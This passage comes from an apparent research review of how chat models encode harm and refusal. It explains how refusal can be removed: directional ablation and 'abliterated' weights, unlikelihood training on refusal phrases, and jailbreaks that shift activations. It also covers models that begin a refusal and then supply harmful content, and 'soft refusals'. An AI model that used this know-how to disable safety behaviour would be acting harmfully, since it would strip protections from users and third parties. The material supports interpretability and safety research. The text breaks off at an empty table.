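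Activations also normally vary little along the refusal direction. Its variance fell in the lowest tenth among random directions matched to the activations' spread, while the precursor's was at about the 37th percentile. Post-training seems to have placed refusal in a part of the residual stream that carried little else.

Steering results from the same model family fit this history. Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions from late in pretraining had modest effects on the finished chat model's refusals, while directions from any post-training checkpoint had much stronger effects. Post-training may have connected the harm signal to refusal. But it also rotated the activations, so the older directions may no longer have matched how the finished model represents harm.

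### What the refusal signal responds to

Reblitz-Richardson used an interchange test to investigate where a new refusal signal gets its information. This form of activation patching copies activations between two requests instead of two models. The paired requests had similar wording but opposite moral verdicts. One might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly.

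The test can copy only part of the difference between the two requests. If h_A and h_B are their activations, the patched activation is in effect

h′ = h_A + P(h_B − h_A)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace. If P keeps everything, h′ equals h_B. The study then measured how far the patch moved the activation along the refusal direction and divided this by the effect of copying everything. It did the same for a moral-judgment direction, which separates approving from disapproving verdicts.

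In the first run, with 23 pairs, the effects on the refusal signal were as follows:

| Part of the difference copied | Share of the full effect on refusal |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything outside the moral subspace | 76% |
| Moral subspace only | 34% |
| Harm direction only | 31% |
| Random subspace of three dimensions | under 1% |

The shares overlap because the harm direction lies partly inside the moral subspace and because the separate effects don't add up exactly to the full effect.

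The harm direction alone had almost as much effect as the whole moral subspace, so refusal in this model seems to depend much more on harm than on other moral content. Without the harm direction, the moral subspace still had about half its effect, but the experiment could not reliably detect an effect that small.

A second test added 19 more pairs, for a total of 42, and copied more and more moral directions. The effect on judgment kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off:

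| Moral directions copied | Share of full effect on refusal | Share of full effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying the harm direction alone gave 0.33 for refusal. The paper concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm but not to most of the moral information the model uses for judgment.

That conclusion covers only a third of the effect. The other two-thirds of what moves the refusal signal between paired requests is absent from the single harm direction, and the study doesn't identify it. Some of it may be harmfulness that one direction doesn't capture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. Maruyama and Pace saw the same variation in OLMo 3, where the directions for violence, drugs and financial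 crime lay close together and the one for privacy violations stayed apart throughout training. Differences in wording between the paired requests could account for another part.

The contrast between refusal and judgment is also less certain than the table suggests. The study's estimate of the gap was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Because the interval includes zero, the two signals may draw on moral content equally. By the study's calculation, resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs.

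These figures measure movement along an internal direction, not refusals. In a test that varied how harmful the user's intention was, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests, so there was little refusal to measure.

The result differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal seems to draw on a broad range of moral content. At layer 12, copying moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while copying the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. The harm direction covered only 3.6% of the moral directions responsible, weighted by their effect on refusal.

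The comparison depends on which layer is tested. In Llama, removing harmful content from the activations lowered the refusal signal at layers 8 to 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, perhaps because refusal was already determined by then. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compared the two models at layer 12. OLMo's shares there were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a much narrower gap than in the table above. The models still differ at that layer, but less than the main results imply.

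A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell between the other two. Its refusal signal responded to more than the harm direction (0.54 against 0.38), but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it depended on moral content as broadly as judgment did. Across the three models, the harm direction alone accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the effect on refusal, so refusal in each model depends partly on harm.

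### The case for a single signal

Some researchers treat the refusal direction as a measure of harm. They have good reason to, because the refusal and harm directions are usually both computed as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in activation space from 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They call it the "refusal feature" and describe it as a linear predictor of how harmful the input is. They then tested four kinds of jailbreak on 400 harmful requests, using Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models. Successful jailbreaks shifted the activations toward the harmless end of this direction much more than expected by chance.

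Yu and colleagues then restored the activations' position along the refusal feature to its average for the original harmful requests, leaving the jailbreak's other changes in place. The attacks mostly stopped working. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks succeed by making malicious prompts look more benign to the model.

The results show that position along this direction matters for refusal, but not whether the jailbreaks lowered perceived harm. Suppose harm and refusal are separate axes, each running from 0 to 4. A typical harmful request is at (4, 4) and a typical harmless one at (0, 0), so the refusal feature points diagonally between the axes. One jailbreak removes only the refusal signal, moving the request to (4, 0). Another halves both signals, moving it to (2, 2). In both cases the position along the diagonal falls from 5.66 to 2.83, even though only the second jailbreak lowers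 the harm signal.

In tests on five model families, *HARC* found that, before the model writes its first token, some attacks suppress the harmfulness direction and others suppress the refusal direction. Different classes of attack occupied different regions of the plane formed by the two directions. Yu and colleagues' explanation may therefore fit some attacks, and Zhao and colleagues' explanation may fit others.

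The recipe also makes cosine similarities hard to interpret. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction from a later position. When both directions came from the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson warns that the second figure is close to circular, because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts at the same position.

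The low cosine in Llama 2 does not by itself show that harm and refusal are separate, because it compares directions from two positions, and a model could encode the same information differently at each. Stronger evidence comes from the exceptional requests, which changed sides between the positions, and from reply inversion, where the two directions had opposite effects.

### Distinct but causally linked

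A model can store harmfulness and refusal as separate signals even if refusal depends on harmfulness. Suppose the harm signal has strength h, and a later layer sets the refusal signal r to h − 2 when h is above 2 and to 0 otherwise. The two signals can have orthogonal directions in the residual stream, but raising h from 0 to 4 still raises r from 0 to 2. Resetting r to 0 afterwards leaves h at 4.

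*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) notes that orthogonal directions needn't be independent when researchers intervene on them. It also identifies several refusal directions that do work independently, so "the" refusal direction may be only one of several that can produce a refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson studied moral judgment, rather than harm, in OLMo-3. The cosine between the model's refusal and moral-judgment directions was 0.10, no more than expected from random directions at that position. Yet deleting the judgment direction raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, while deleting any of five random directions left refusals at 62. The study does not establish whether the judgment direction contributes to refusal or overlaps with something that does.

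The most direct evidence for harm comes from deleting a harm direction and counting refusals. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) computed the direction at each layer that best distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. They found that activations for harmful prompts start near zero along these directions, rise steadily through the middle layers and end strongly positive, while activations for harmless prompts show no such rise.

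They then took 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse and deleted the harm direction at a single layer:

| Where the deletion took place | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Early layer | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer where the signal rises fastest | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Late layer | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Deleting the direction in the middle of the network, where the signal rises fastest, cut refusals by about 34 percentage points. Deleting it elsewhere cut them by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Refusal in these models therefore depends partly on something along that direction in the middle of the network.

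It is less clear whether that something is harm. The researchers computed the direction at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses, so deleting it may have removed some of the refusal signal along with the harm signal. The researchers also didn't test a random direction at the same layer for comparison, although the small effects at other depths make general damage an unlikely explanation.

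The models still refused about 60% of the prompts. Deleting one direction often leaves the same information readable from other directions, as Jiang's experiments showed, and later layers could have rebuilt the signal. So the remaining refusals don't show that refusal is mostly independent of harm.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined the link between harm and refusal using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, automatically labelled "risky behavior", became active on the word "overdosing". The study identified separate sets of features for harm and for refusal in Llama and Gemma models. Suppressing the harm features affected the refusal features downstream, for adult content in Llama and for child abuse and illegal content in Gemma.

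Together, these results suggest that an aligned model stores harmfulness and refusal as two distinct signals, and that the harm signal helps cause refusal. It isn't the only cause, because refusal also responds to things that no single harm direction captures. The influence seems to run mainly one way, since raising the harm signal produces refusals but adding the refusal direction doesn't make a model call a harmless request harmful.

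An intervention aimed at refusal can therefore leave harm recognition intact, but it may not in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal draws on moral content more broadly, deleting the refusal direction also made the model's moral judgments less accurate.

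## What does unlikelihood training on refusal phrases change?

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of chosen tokens, so a researcher could use it to make refusal phrases rare. The loss depends only on the probability of those phrases, not on whether the request is harmful. It could weaken a model's internal harm signal or barely change it, depending on how the model stores and uses that signal. No published study appears to have trained a model's weights this way and then probed the model for the signal, so this section relies on the mathematics, a toy model and experiments with related methods.

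### A loss for unwanted tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the method to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always picked the most likely next token, 44% of the four-word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability. They added a term that penalises it for giving unwanted tokens a high probability:

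L = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over the unwanted tokens c

The number α sets the weight of the penalty. For a single unwanted token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). It is 2.30 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.01.

One version of the training lowered the probability of words that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next word. Another version penalised repeated phrases in the model's own output. Using both versions together reduced repeats from 44% to 5.8%, while the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

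Unlikelihood training to suppress refusals would treat the tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", as unwanted. The loss would work the same way as for any other unwanted tokens, because it contains no information about why a token is unwanted.

### The gradient on the logits

A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the model. Training moves each number a small step against its gradient. Let r be the refusal token, z_r its logit and p its probability. Softmax has these derivatives:

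∂p/∂z_r = p(1 − p)

∂p/∂z_j = −p·p_j, for every other token j

The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). Multiplying gives the gradient of the loss on each logit:

∂L/∂z_r = p

∂L/∂z_j = −p·p_j/(1 − p)

These match the unlikelihood terms in the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive, with the sign reversed because they work with the negative of the loss. Each step lowers the refusal token's logit in proportion to p and raises all the others. The fraction p_j/(1 − p) is token j's share of the probability outside the refusal token. These shares add up to 1, so the increases in the other logits add up to the decrease in the refusal token's logit.

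Suppose "Sorry" has probability 0.90, "Unfortunately" 0.06 and "Here" 0.04. The gradients of the unlikelihood loss on "Sorry" with respect to the three logits are 0.90, −0.54 and −0.36, so training raises the logit of "Unfortunately" more than that of "Here". "Unfortunately" also tends to open a refusal, so a model trained against a short list of phrases could learn to refuse in other words. Its measured refusal probability would then fall while it continued to refuse.

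A loss on a whole phrase spreads its push differently. If the phrase has probability P and its t-th token has probability p_t, the gradient on that token's logit is

P(1 − p_t)/(1 − P)

In the earlier example, "I'm sorry" had probability 0.378, from token probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. The gradients are 0.18 for "I", 0.24 for "'m" and 0.06 for "sorry", so the largest is on the least probable token. Penalising the three tokens separately would give gradients of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. The 0.70 gradient on "I" would also make helpful replies that begin with "I" less likely.

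### From the logits to the last hidden state

Let h be the residual stream after the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the first token of its reply. Leaving out a normalisation step that most models apply first, each logit is z_i = u_i · h, where u_i is token i's row in the output matrix. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂h = p·u_r − Σ [p·p_j/(1 − p)]·u_j = p(u_r − ū)

Here ū is the average of the other tokens' rows, weighted by their shares. Training changes the model's weights so that h moves away from the refusal token's row and toward the other tokens' rows. This push is along a single direction, which depends on words and not on harm. If the last layer also holds a harm signal at right angles to that direction, the loss does not push on it directly.

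Earlier layers are more exposed to the training. The gradient flows back to every computation that moved the hidden state h toward refusal. Through attention, this includes computations at the end of the request, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* located the harmfulness signal. If that signal helps cause refusal, weakening it is one way to lower the loss.

Harmful requests also receive almost all of the push, because its size equals the refusal probability, which might be 0.9 for a harmful request and 0.01 for a harmless one. The states for harmful requests therefore move toward those for harmless requests along u_r − ū. A probe that relied on this direction would get worse even if the model still represented harm well in other directions or at earlier layers.

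### Why the push fades

A developer could instead minimise log p directly. Researchers often do this in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen data. They call it gradient ascent, because it reverses ordinary training. The gradient of log p is 1 − p on the refusal token's logit and −p_j on every other logit, so the gradient on h is (1 − p)(u_r − ū). The direction is the same as before, but the size changes in the opposite way:

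| Refusal probability p | Push from −log(1 − p) | Push from log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training changes the model strongly while refusal is common and very little once it is rare. Gradient ascent, which minimises the log probability of refusal, starts slowly and keeps changing the model after refusal has gone, a pattern that *CE-U* (2025) criticises. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes what it calls catastrophic collapse, in which a model's usefulness quickly drops to zero, to these continued updates. According to *Stable Forgetting* (2025), gradient ascent can also make weights and gradients grow without limit.

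If a loss stops pushing during training, the behaviour it was meant to remove may be easy to restore. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a loss "token-saturating" if its push on a token vanishes as the token becomes unlikely. The unlikelihood loss fits this definition. They tested 14 unlearning methods, and after each one, fine-tuning on 20 forgotten examples brought back much of the other forgotten material. For the saturating methods, they explain that the push to forget fades while the losses that protect the model's other knowledge keep limiting how far the model changes.

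By the same reasoning, refusals suppressed through unlikelihood training might return after a little retraining, though this is untested. Some of the 14 methods were fragile even though they weren't saturating, so saturation can't fully explain the fragility.

The push may also fade less in practice than the table suggests. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a small gradient can still produce a sizeable step. How much a small gradient matters depends on what other losses the developer is training on at the same time.

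### A toy model

A model with three adjustable numbers shows what the loss can do to a harm signal. Its refusal logit and refusal probability are

z = w·a·x + b, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where x is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The number a is the strength of the harm signal, w is how strongly later layers turn that signal into refusal, and b is the tendency to refuse regardless of the request. The gradients of −log(1 − p) for a harmful request are p·w for a, p·a for w and p for b.

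Let w = a = 3 and b = −5, so that z = 4 and p = 0.98. With a step size of 0.1, the first step subtracts 0.1 × 0.98 × 3 = 0.29 from both a and w, and 0.10 from b. The table shows four steps. Its last column gives the AUROC a refitted probe would reach if noise with a standard deviation of 1 were added to the harm signal for both kinds of request.

| Steps | Refusal probability | a | b | Probe AUROC |
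|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 3.00 | −5.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.71 | −5.10 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.46 | −5.19 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.29 | −5.26 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 2.17 | −5.31 | 0.94 |

The harm signal is 28% weaker but still easy to detect. Refusal has fallen much further because it depends on the product of w and a, which has dropped from 9 to 4.7.

The push then fades, and it takes roughly 200 more steps to bring the refusal probability down to 0.01. By then, a is about 1.16 and the probe's AUROC is 0.79. Another 20 steps would barely change a, but if training switched to minimising log p at that point, 20 steps would shrink a to about 0.14 and the probe would do little better than guessing.

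The loss is the same for other changes that produce this refusal probability. The probability would also be 0.36, and the loss 0.45, if w alone had dropped to 1.47, if a alone had dropped to 1.47, or if b alone had dropped to −9.58. A drop in w is a bypass, a drop in a weakens the harm signal itself, and a drop in b raises the threshold the signal must pass.

Which number moves most depends on where the model starts. The gradient on a is proportional to w and the gradient on w is proportional to a, so the smaller of the two changes faster. All three models below start with a refusal probability of 0.98 and take one step of the same size:

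| Starting values | Refusal probability after one step | Harm signal left |
|---|---|---|
| w = 3, a = 3 | 0.90 | 90% |
| w = 1, a = 9 | 0.02 | 99% |
| w = 9, a = 1 | 0.02 | 12% |

Training leaves the second model's harm signal almost intact but mostly stops it from triggering refusal, while the third model loses most of the signal, although their replies would look the same. In a real model, the balance between these effects would depend on how sensitive refusal is to the weights that produce the harm signal compared with those that use it. Real models probably also hold several copies of the signal, and training could weaken the one that drives refusal while leaving others detectable.

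### What would protect the harm signal

If the model also needs the signal *a* to predict text or answer questions, lowering *a* makes it worse at those tasks, and any training on them counteracts the decrease. There is some reason to think that language models do use the signal this way. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found, as Lee and colleagues did, that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts. The MLP layers in their chat versions wrote refusal into the residual stream more strongly and more specifically. In the toy model's terms, the base models already had *a*, and chat training strengthened *w*. Since the base models learned the distinction from predicting text, it probably helps them predict text.

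A penalty for drifting from the original model could also help, depending on what it measures. For a harmless request x is 0, so the refusal logit is just b. A penalty on changes to the model's answers to harmless requests would therefore hold b in place but would not protect a. A penalty on changes to any of the weights would protect both a and w, so it would preserve recognition partly by preserving refusal. A penalty on changes to the harm signal itself would protect a but let w fall, which favours bypass.

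Tian and colleagues measured drift in five models fine-tuned on harmful examples, with and without a defence. The defence kept the first-token probabilities close to the original model's and also trained the model on complete refusals. The harmfulness direction rotated by an average of 54 degrees without the defence and 20 degrees with it. Because the defence also preserved much of the models' refusal behaviour, the result doesn't show that a drift penalty would protect harm recognition in a model that had stopped refusing.

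### What would wear it down

Training on other tasks can damage a signal more than the loss that suppresses its output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, showed this in a small network that compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, by penalising the size of B's output. Like the unlikelihood loss, this penalty targets an output and not the signal behind it.

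They first froze the part of the network that produces the four numbers. The output for B fell to almost zero and no longer distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it (AUROC 0.505). Restoring only the output's bias raised the AUROC to 0.815, so the network still held a signal for B that a threshold had hidden.

They then unfroze the rest of the network and trained it further on different parts of the loss:

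| Further training | Strength of B's internal signal | Linear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| B's own output only | 0.176 | 0.882 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B removed from the inputs | 0.200 | 0.702 |

B's own loss weakened its signal by only 12%. Training the other outputs nearly eliminated the signal, because B shared the same four numbers with the other features but was independent of them, so its signal only interfered with their reconstruction. Some information about B remained, since a more flexible classifier based on decision trees still detected it with an AUROC of 0.718.

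Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave this way. Harmfulness is probably less independent of everything else than B was, because it goes along with particular topics, intentions and words. But any part of the harm signal that serves only to trigger refusal might fade in the same way once refusal is gone. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would add to this fading.

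### Evidence from related methods

Papers on attacks have shown that suppressing refusal phrases can make models comply with harmful requests, but compliance alone doesn't measure whether a model recognizes harm. Zhang and colleagues tried to use a probe to determine whether encoded prompts damage a model's representation of harm or only the model's use of it, but withdrew the attempt because the probe wasn't reliable enough.

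The closest measurements come from image classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used several unlearning methods to make classifiers forget a category. One method, NegGrad+, lowers the probability of the unwanted category by gradient ascent while training on the remaining categories. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, NegGrad+ cut accuracy on the forgotten category from 94% to 0%. A probe refitted to the network's last layer of features still identified 67% of those images correctly.

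The network may not have remembered the category. A probe got 77% on another network that had never seen the category during training, because features learned from other pictures were enough to tell it apart. Gradient ascent had therefore removed some information that a probe can normally read even for a category the network never trained on. A base model offers a similar comparison for harm recognition.

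Gao and colleagues also trained only the final classification layer, leaving the features unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten category again fell to 0, and accuracy on the others was 93.1%, about the same as when they trained the whole network. Accuracy on a category can therefore fall to 0 without any change in the features. Similarly, training could in principle suppress a language model's refusal words by changing only its output matrix, although those words also appear in many harmless replies.

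Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely and a rejected one less likely. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used it to reduce toxic output in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After training, every set of weights, including the vectors that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The model avoided toxic language through many small changes that added up.

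*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that DPO's effect was spread across all the neurons in the MLP layers, even though the previous result looks like a bypass. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved them toward it. If unlikelihood training spreads its effects as widely, looking for one broken link between harm and refusal may miss most of what changed. Both studies concern the production of toxic words, though, and a model could stop producing them without any change in how it recognises harmful requests.

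### Opening with a refusal is not refusing

Unlikelihood training on opening phrases directly changes only how replies begin. Let q be the probability that a reply opens with a refusal phrase, c the chance that such a reply really does withhold the harmful content, and d the chance that a reply with some other opening withholds it anyway. The probability that the model withholds the content is then

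q·c + (1 − q)·d

Suppose training lowers q, the probability that a reply contains a refusal phrase, from 0.9 to 0.1. Let c be the chance that a reply with the phrase withholds the requested content, and d the chance that a reply without it does. If c stays at 0.95 and d is 0.1, the overall chance of withholding falls from 0.87 to 0.19. If d is 0.6, it falls only from 0.92 to 0.64. The same change in refusal probability can therefore have very different effects on what users receive. Training may also change c and d indirectly, since the same weights produce both kinds of reply.

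The value of c can be low. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples, and 83 of its 110 replies began as refusals but then supplied harmful content. These included 9 of the 10 replies to requests where the probability of opening with a refusal was between 0.3 and 0.6. In a model like this, suppressing the opening phrases would remove the refusal wording from many replies that were already harmful. A chat model without harmful fine-tuning probably completes more of the refusals it starts.

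How a response opens still affects whether the model complies with harmful requests. Before the harmful fine-tuning, steering the same coding model's activations away from refusal made refusal openings less likely and raised harmful compliance from about 10% to 63% on a set of 30 requests.

Their defence experiments show how much depends on the words after the opening. They fine-tuned five models on harmful examples while also training them to refuse, and measured harmful compliance on three sets of requests for malicious code:

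| Training | Average harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Original models, no fine-tuning | 52% |
| Harmful examples only | 95% |
| Plus keeping first-token probabilities close to the original | 72% |
| Plus the above and training on the first refusal token | 62% |
| Plus the above and training on the complete refusal | 23% |

Protecting the first token left most of the harmful compliance in place, but training on the complete refusal reduced it to well below the original models' level. The last two rows differ only in the later tokens of the refusal, so those tokens account for the drop of 39 percentage points between them.

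*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the term "soft refusals" for responses that steer a harmful request toward harmless content without openly declining it. These responses can make d greater than zero. A model trained against refusal phrases might also respond this way, and its refusal probability would then be close to zero even though it still recognised the request as harmful and acted on that recognition.

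## What remains after the refusal direction is removed?

Directional ablation removes one direction from a model's activations, whereas unlikelihood training makes refusal phrases rarer through whatever changes the optimiser finds. In several chat models, ablation stops most refusals while moral content stays readable and benchmark scores barely change. But the published tests are weaker evidence about harm recognition than they first appear, and ablated models also behave differently on tasks unrelated to refusal.

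### What the formula removes

For an activation h and a refusal direction r of length 1, directional ablation computes

h′ = h − (h · r)r

Researchers use the same deletion to test probes, except that they remove the probe's direction instead of r. Here, the deletion sets the component along r to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged.

Here is an example in two dimensions, with r = (1, 0). The average harmless request is at (0, 0) and the average harmful request at (2.4, 3.2), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The averages are 4 apart, and the line between them has a cosine of 0.6 with r. For the average harmful request, h · r is 2.4, so

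h′ = (2.4, 3.2) − 2.4 × (1, 0) = (0, 3.2)

The harm signal loses the part that lay along r and keeps the rest, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2. In general, a gap g becomes g√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the harm direction and r. A small overlap costs almost nothing, and a near-complete overlap costs most of the signal:

| Cosine between harm direction and r | Gap after ablation | AUROC of a refitted probe |
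|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 3.20 | 0.988 |
| 0.977 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The cosines of 0.1 and 0.977 are the earlier figures for Llama 2 and GPT-OSS-20B.

In the 0.6 case, a frozen probe along the old harm direction would still separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.988. But the average score for harmful requests would fall from 4 to 2.56, and the share passing the old cutoff of 2 would fall from 98% to 76%, so accuracy at that cutoff would exaggerate the loss of separation.

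When r is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, the last row of the table applies at the layer and position where researchers computed r, so any linear harm signal that survives in a real model must be at other layers or positions. The overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions also changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found that the two diverge most in the late layers, so ablation probably removes a different share of the harm signal at each layer.

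The formula gives the loss only at the point where the ablation acts, and later layers can add to it. Wollschläger et al. found that removing either of two refusal directions at right angles weakened the other in later layers. In the example above, suppose a later layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. The second coordinate of the average harmful request would then grow from 3.2 to 4.4 in the original model but stay at 3.2 in the ablated one.

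### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) popularized this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they computed a difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then removed that one direction throughout the residual stream. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterward, they refused far fewer and often produced unsafe content. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests.

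Building the same change into the weights makes it permanent, and people often call the result an "abliterated" model. Such models did about as well as before on general tests. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

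They called r the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and they acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger instead.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" leaves it unclear whether the refusal direction also affects how harmful a request seems to the model. Adding the direction while Gemma 7B answered a question about the health benefits of yoga made the model refuse and explain that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have raised perceived harm, or the model may have started to refuse and then given the usual reason. The reply-inversion test in Zhao and colleagues' study favours the second explanation, since adding the refusal direction there didn't make the model call a harmless request harmful.

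A comparison with earlier work also suggests that r is more than a harm signal. Arditi and colleagues found a string of nonsense text that stopped a small Qwen model from refusing and strongly suppressed r. Zou and colleagues had found that such strings barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. But the two studies used different models and directions, and Arditi and colleagues tested only one string.

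Some evidence also suggests that an ablated model can still act on harmfulness when something else prompts it to. Llama 2's default system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation, contains safety guidelines. With this prompt, the ablated 7B model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests, compared with 79.9% without it. The study didn't test whether the prompt also made the ablated model withhold answers to harmless requests, so the drop might reflect general caution. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompt doesn't fully explain why Llama 2 and Qwen models responded so differently to their system prompts.

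### More than one route to refusal

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", the title of the 2024 paper, is a stronger claim than later evidence supports. Wollschläger et al. searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found regions with up to five dimensions in which each direction they sampled could control refusal. Removing several independent directions at once suppressed refusal more than removing one, which wouldn't be expected if they all carried the same signal.

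In Gemma 2 9B, removing the usual averaged refusal direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, whereas removing an optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, removing the optimised directions lowered the score by about 40% less than removing the averaged ones. Some of the drop therefore came from removing other information mixed into the averaged direction, and could be avoided while still removing refusal.

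Models also refuse for reasons other than danger, such as when a request is incomplete, needs abilities the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

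As the strength of any added direction grew, the models refused harmful and harmless requests alike, but the style of refusal differed between directions. Some led to moral objections, and others to remarks about not being human or not understanding the question.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. On prompts from all the categories, removing a direction computed from a single category turned at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81.1% into answers in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a core, with extra components for particular kinds of refusal. They traced that core to a small set of sparse-autoencoder features that recurred across the categories.

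The reported numbers do not all fit together easily. Removing a general safety direction reportedly made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the other categories. Yet in the mixed pool, the same direction changed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. The existence of several components seems well supported, but the size of the shared core is less certain.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated two of these components in Gemma-2-9B. One group of features was aligned with refusals of harmful requests and the other with refusals of questions about the model itself:

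| Features removed | Refusals, harmful requests | Refusals, questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First group | 55% | 100% |
| Second group | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features changed nothing. The large fall in refusals shown by the last figure in the table is mostly a change of wording, because that figure comes from a classifier that searches for stock phrases. A language model judging the same replies classified 40% as formal refusals, 50% as deflections, and 10% as neither. The original model had refused 65% and deflected 35%.

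In some models, removing a single direction is not enough to turn refusals into coherent compliance. Reblitz-Richardson tested three directions on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, using held-out requests from a range of categories. One direction turned 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and another turned none. The third removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

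Even in OLMo-3, where removing one direction can eliminate refusal, the result depends on how the direction is removed. Altering the weights eliminated refusal, but when Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from the activations after one layer, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model switched from complying to refusing on 33 requests and from refusing to complying on 17. All 17 replies newly counted as compliant began by agreeing and then redirected the user. Removing random directions at the same place changed no decisions.

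A single direction can control refusal even when many parts of the model contribute to it. Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal in OLMo-3 to many attention heads, the units that carry information between token positions. The most important head supplied 11.7% of the measured contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. They all write into the same narrow set of directions, so removing one direction can cancel the contributions of dozens of heads without altering the information they read.

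### What happens to moral knowledge

The most detailed before-and-after measurements also come from Reblitz-Richardson. The study removed one refusal direction from each of three models and counted refusals on held-out harmful requests. It then trained new probes to recognise moral content and asked each model to judge 48 moral scenarios:

| Model | Refusal rate before and after | Moral-content probe before and after | Correct judgments before and after |
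|---|---|---|---|
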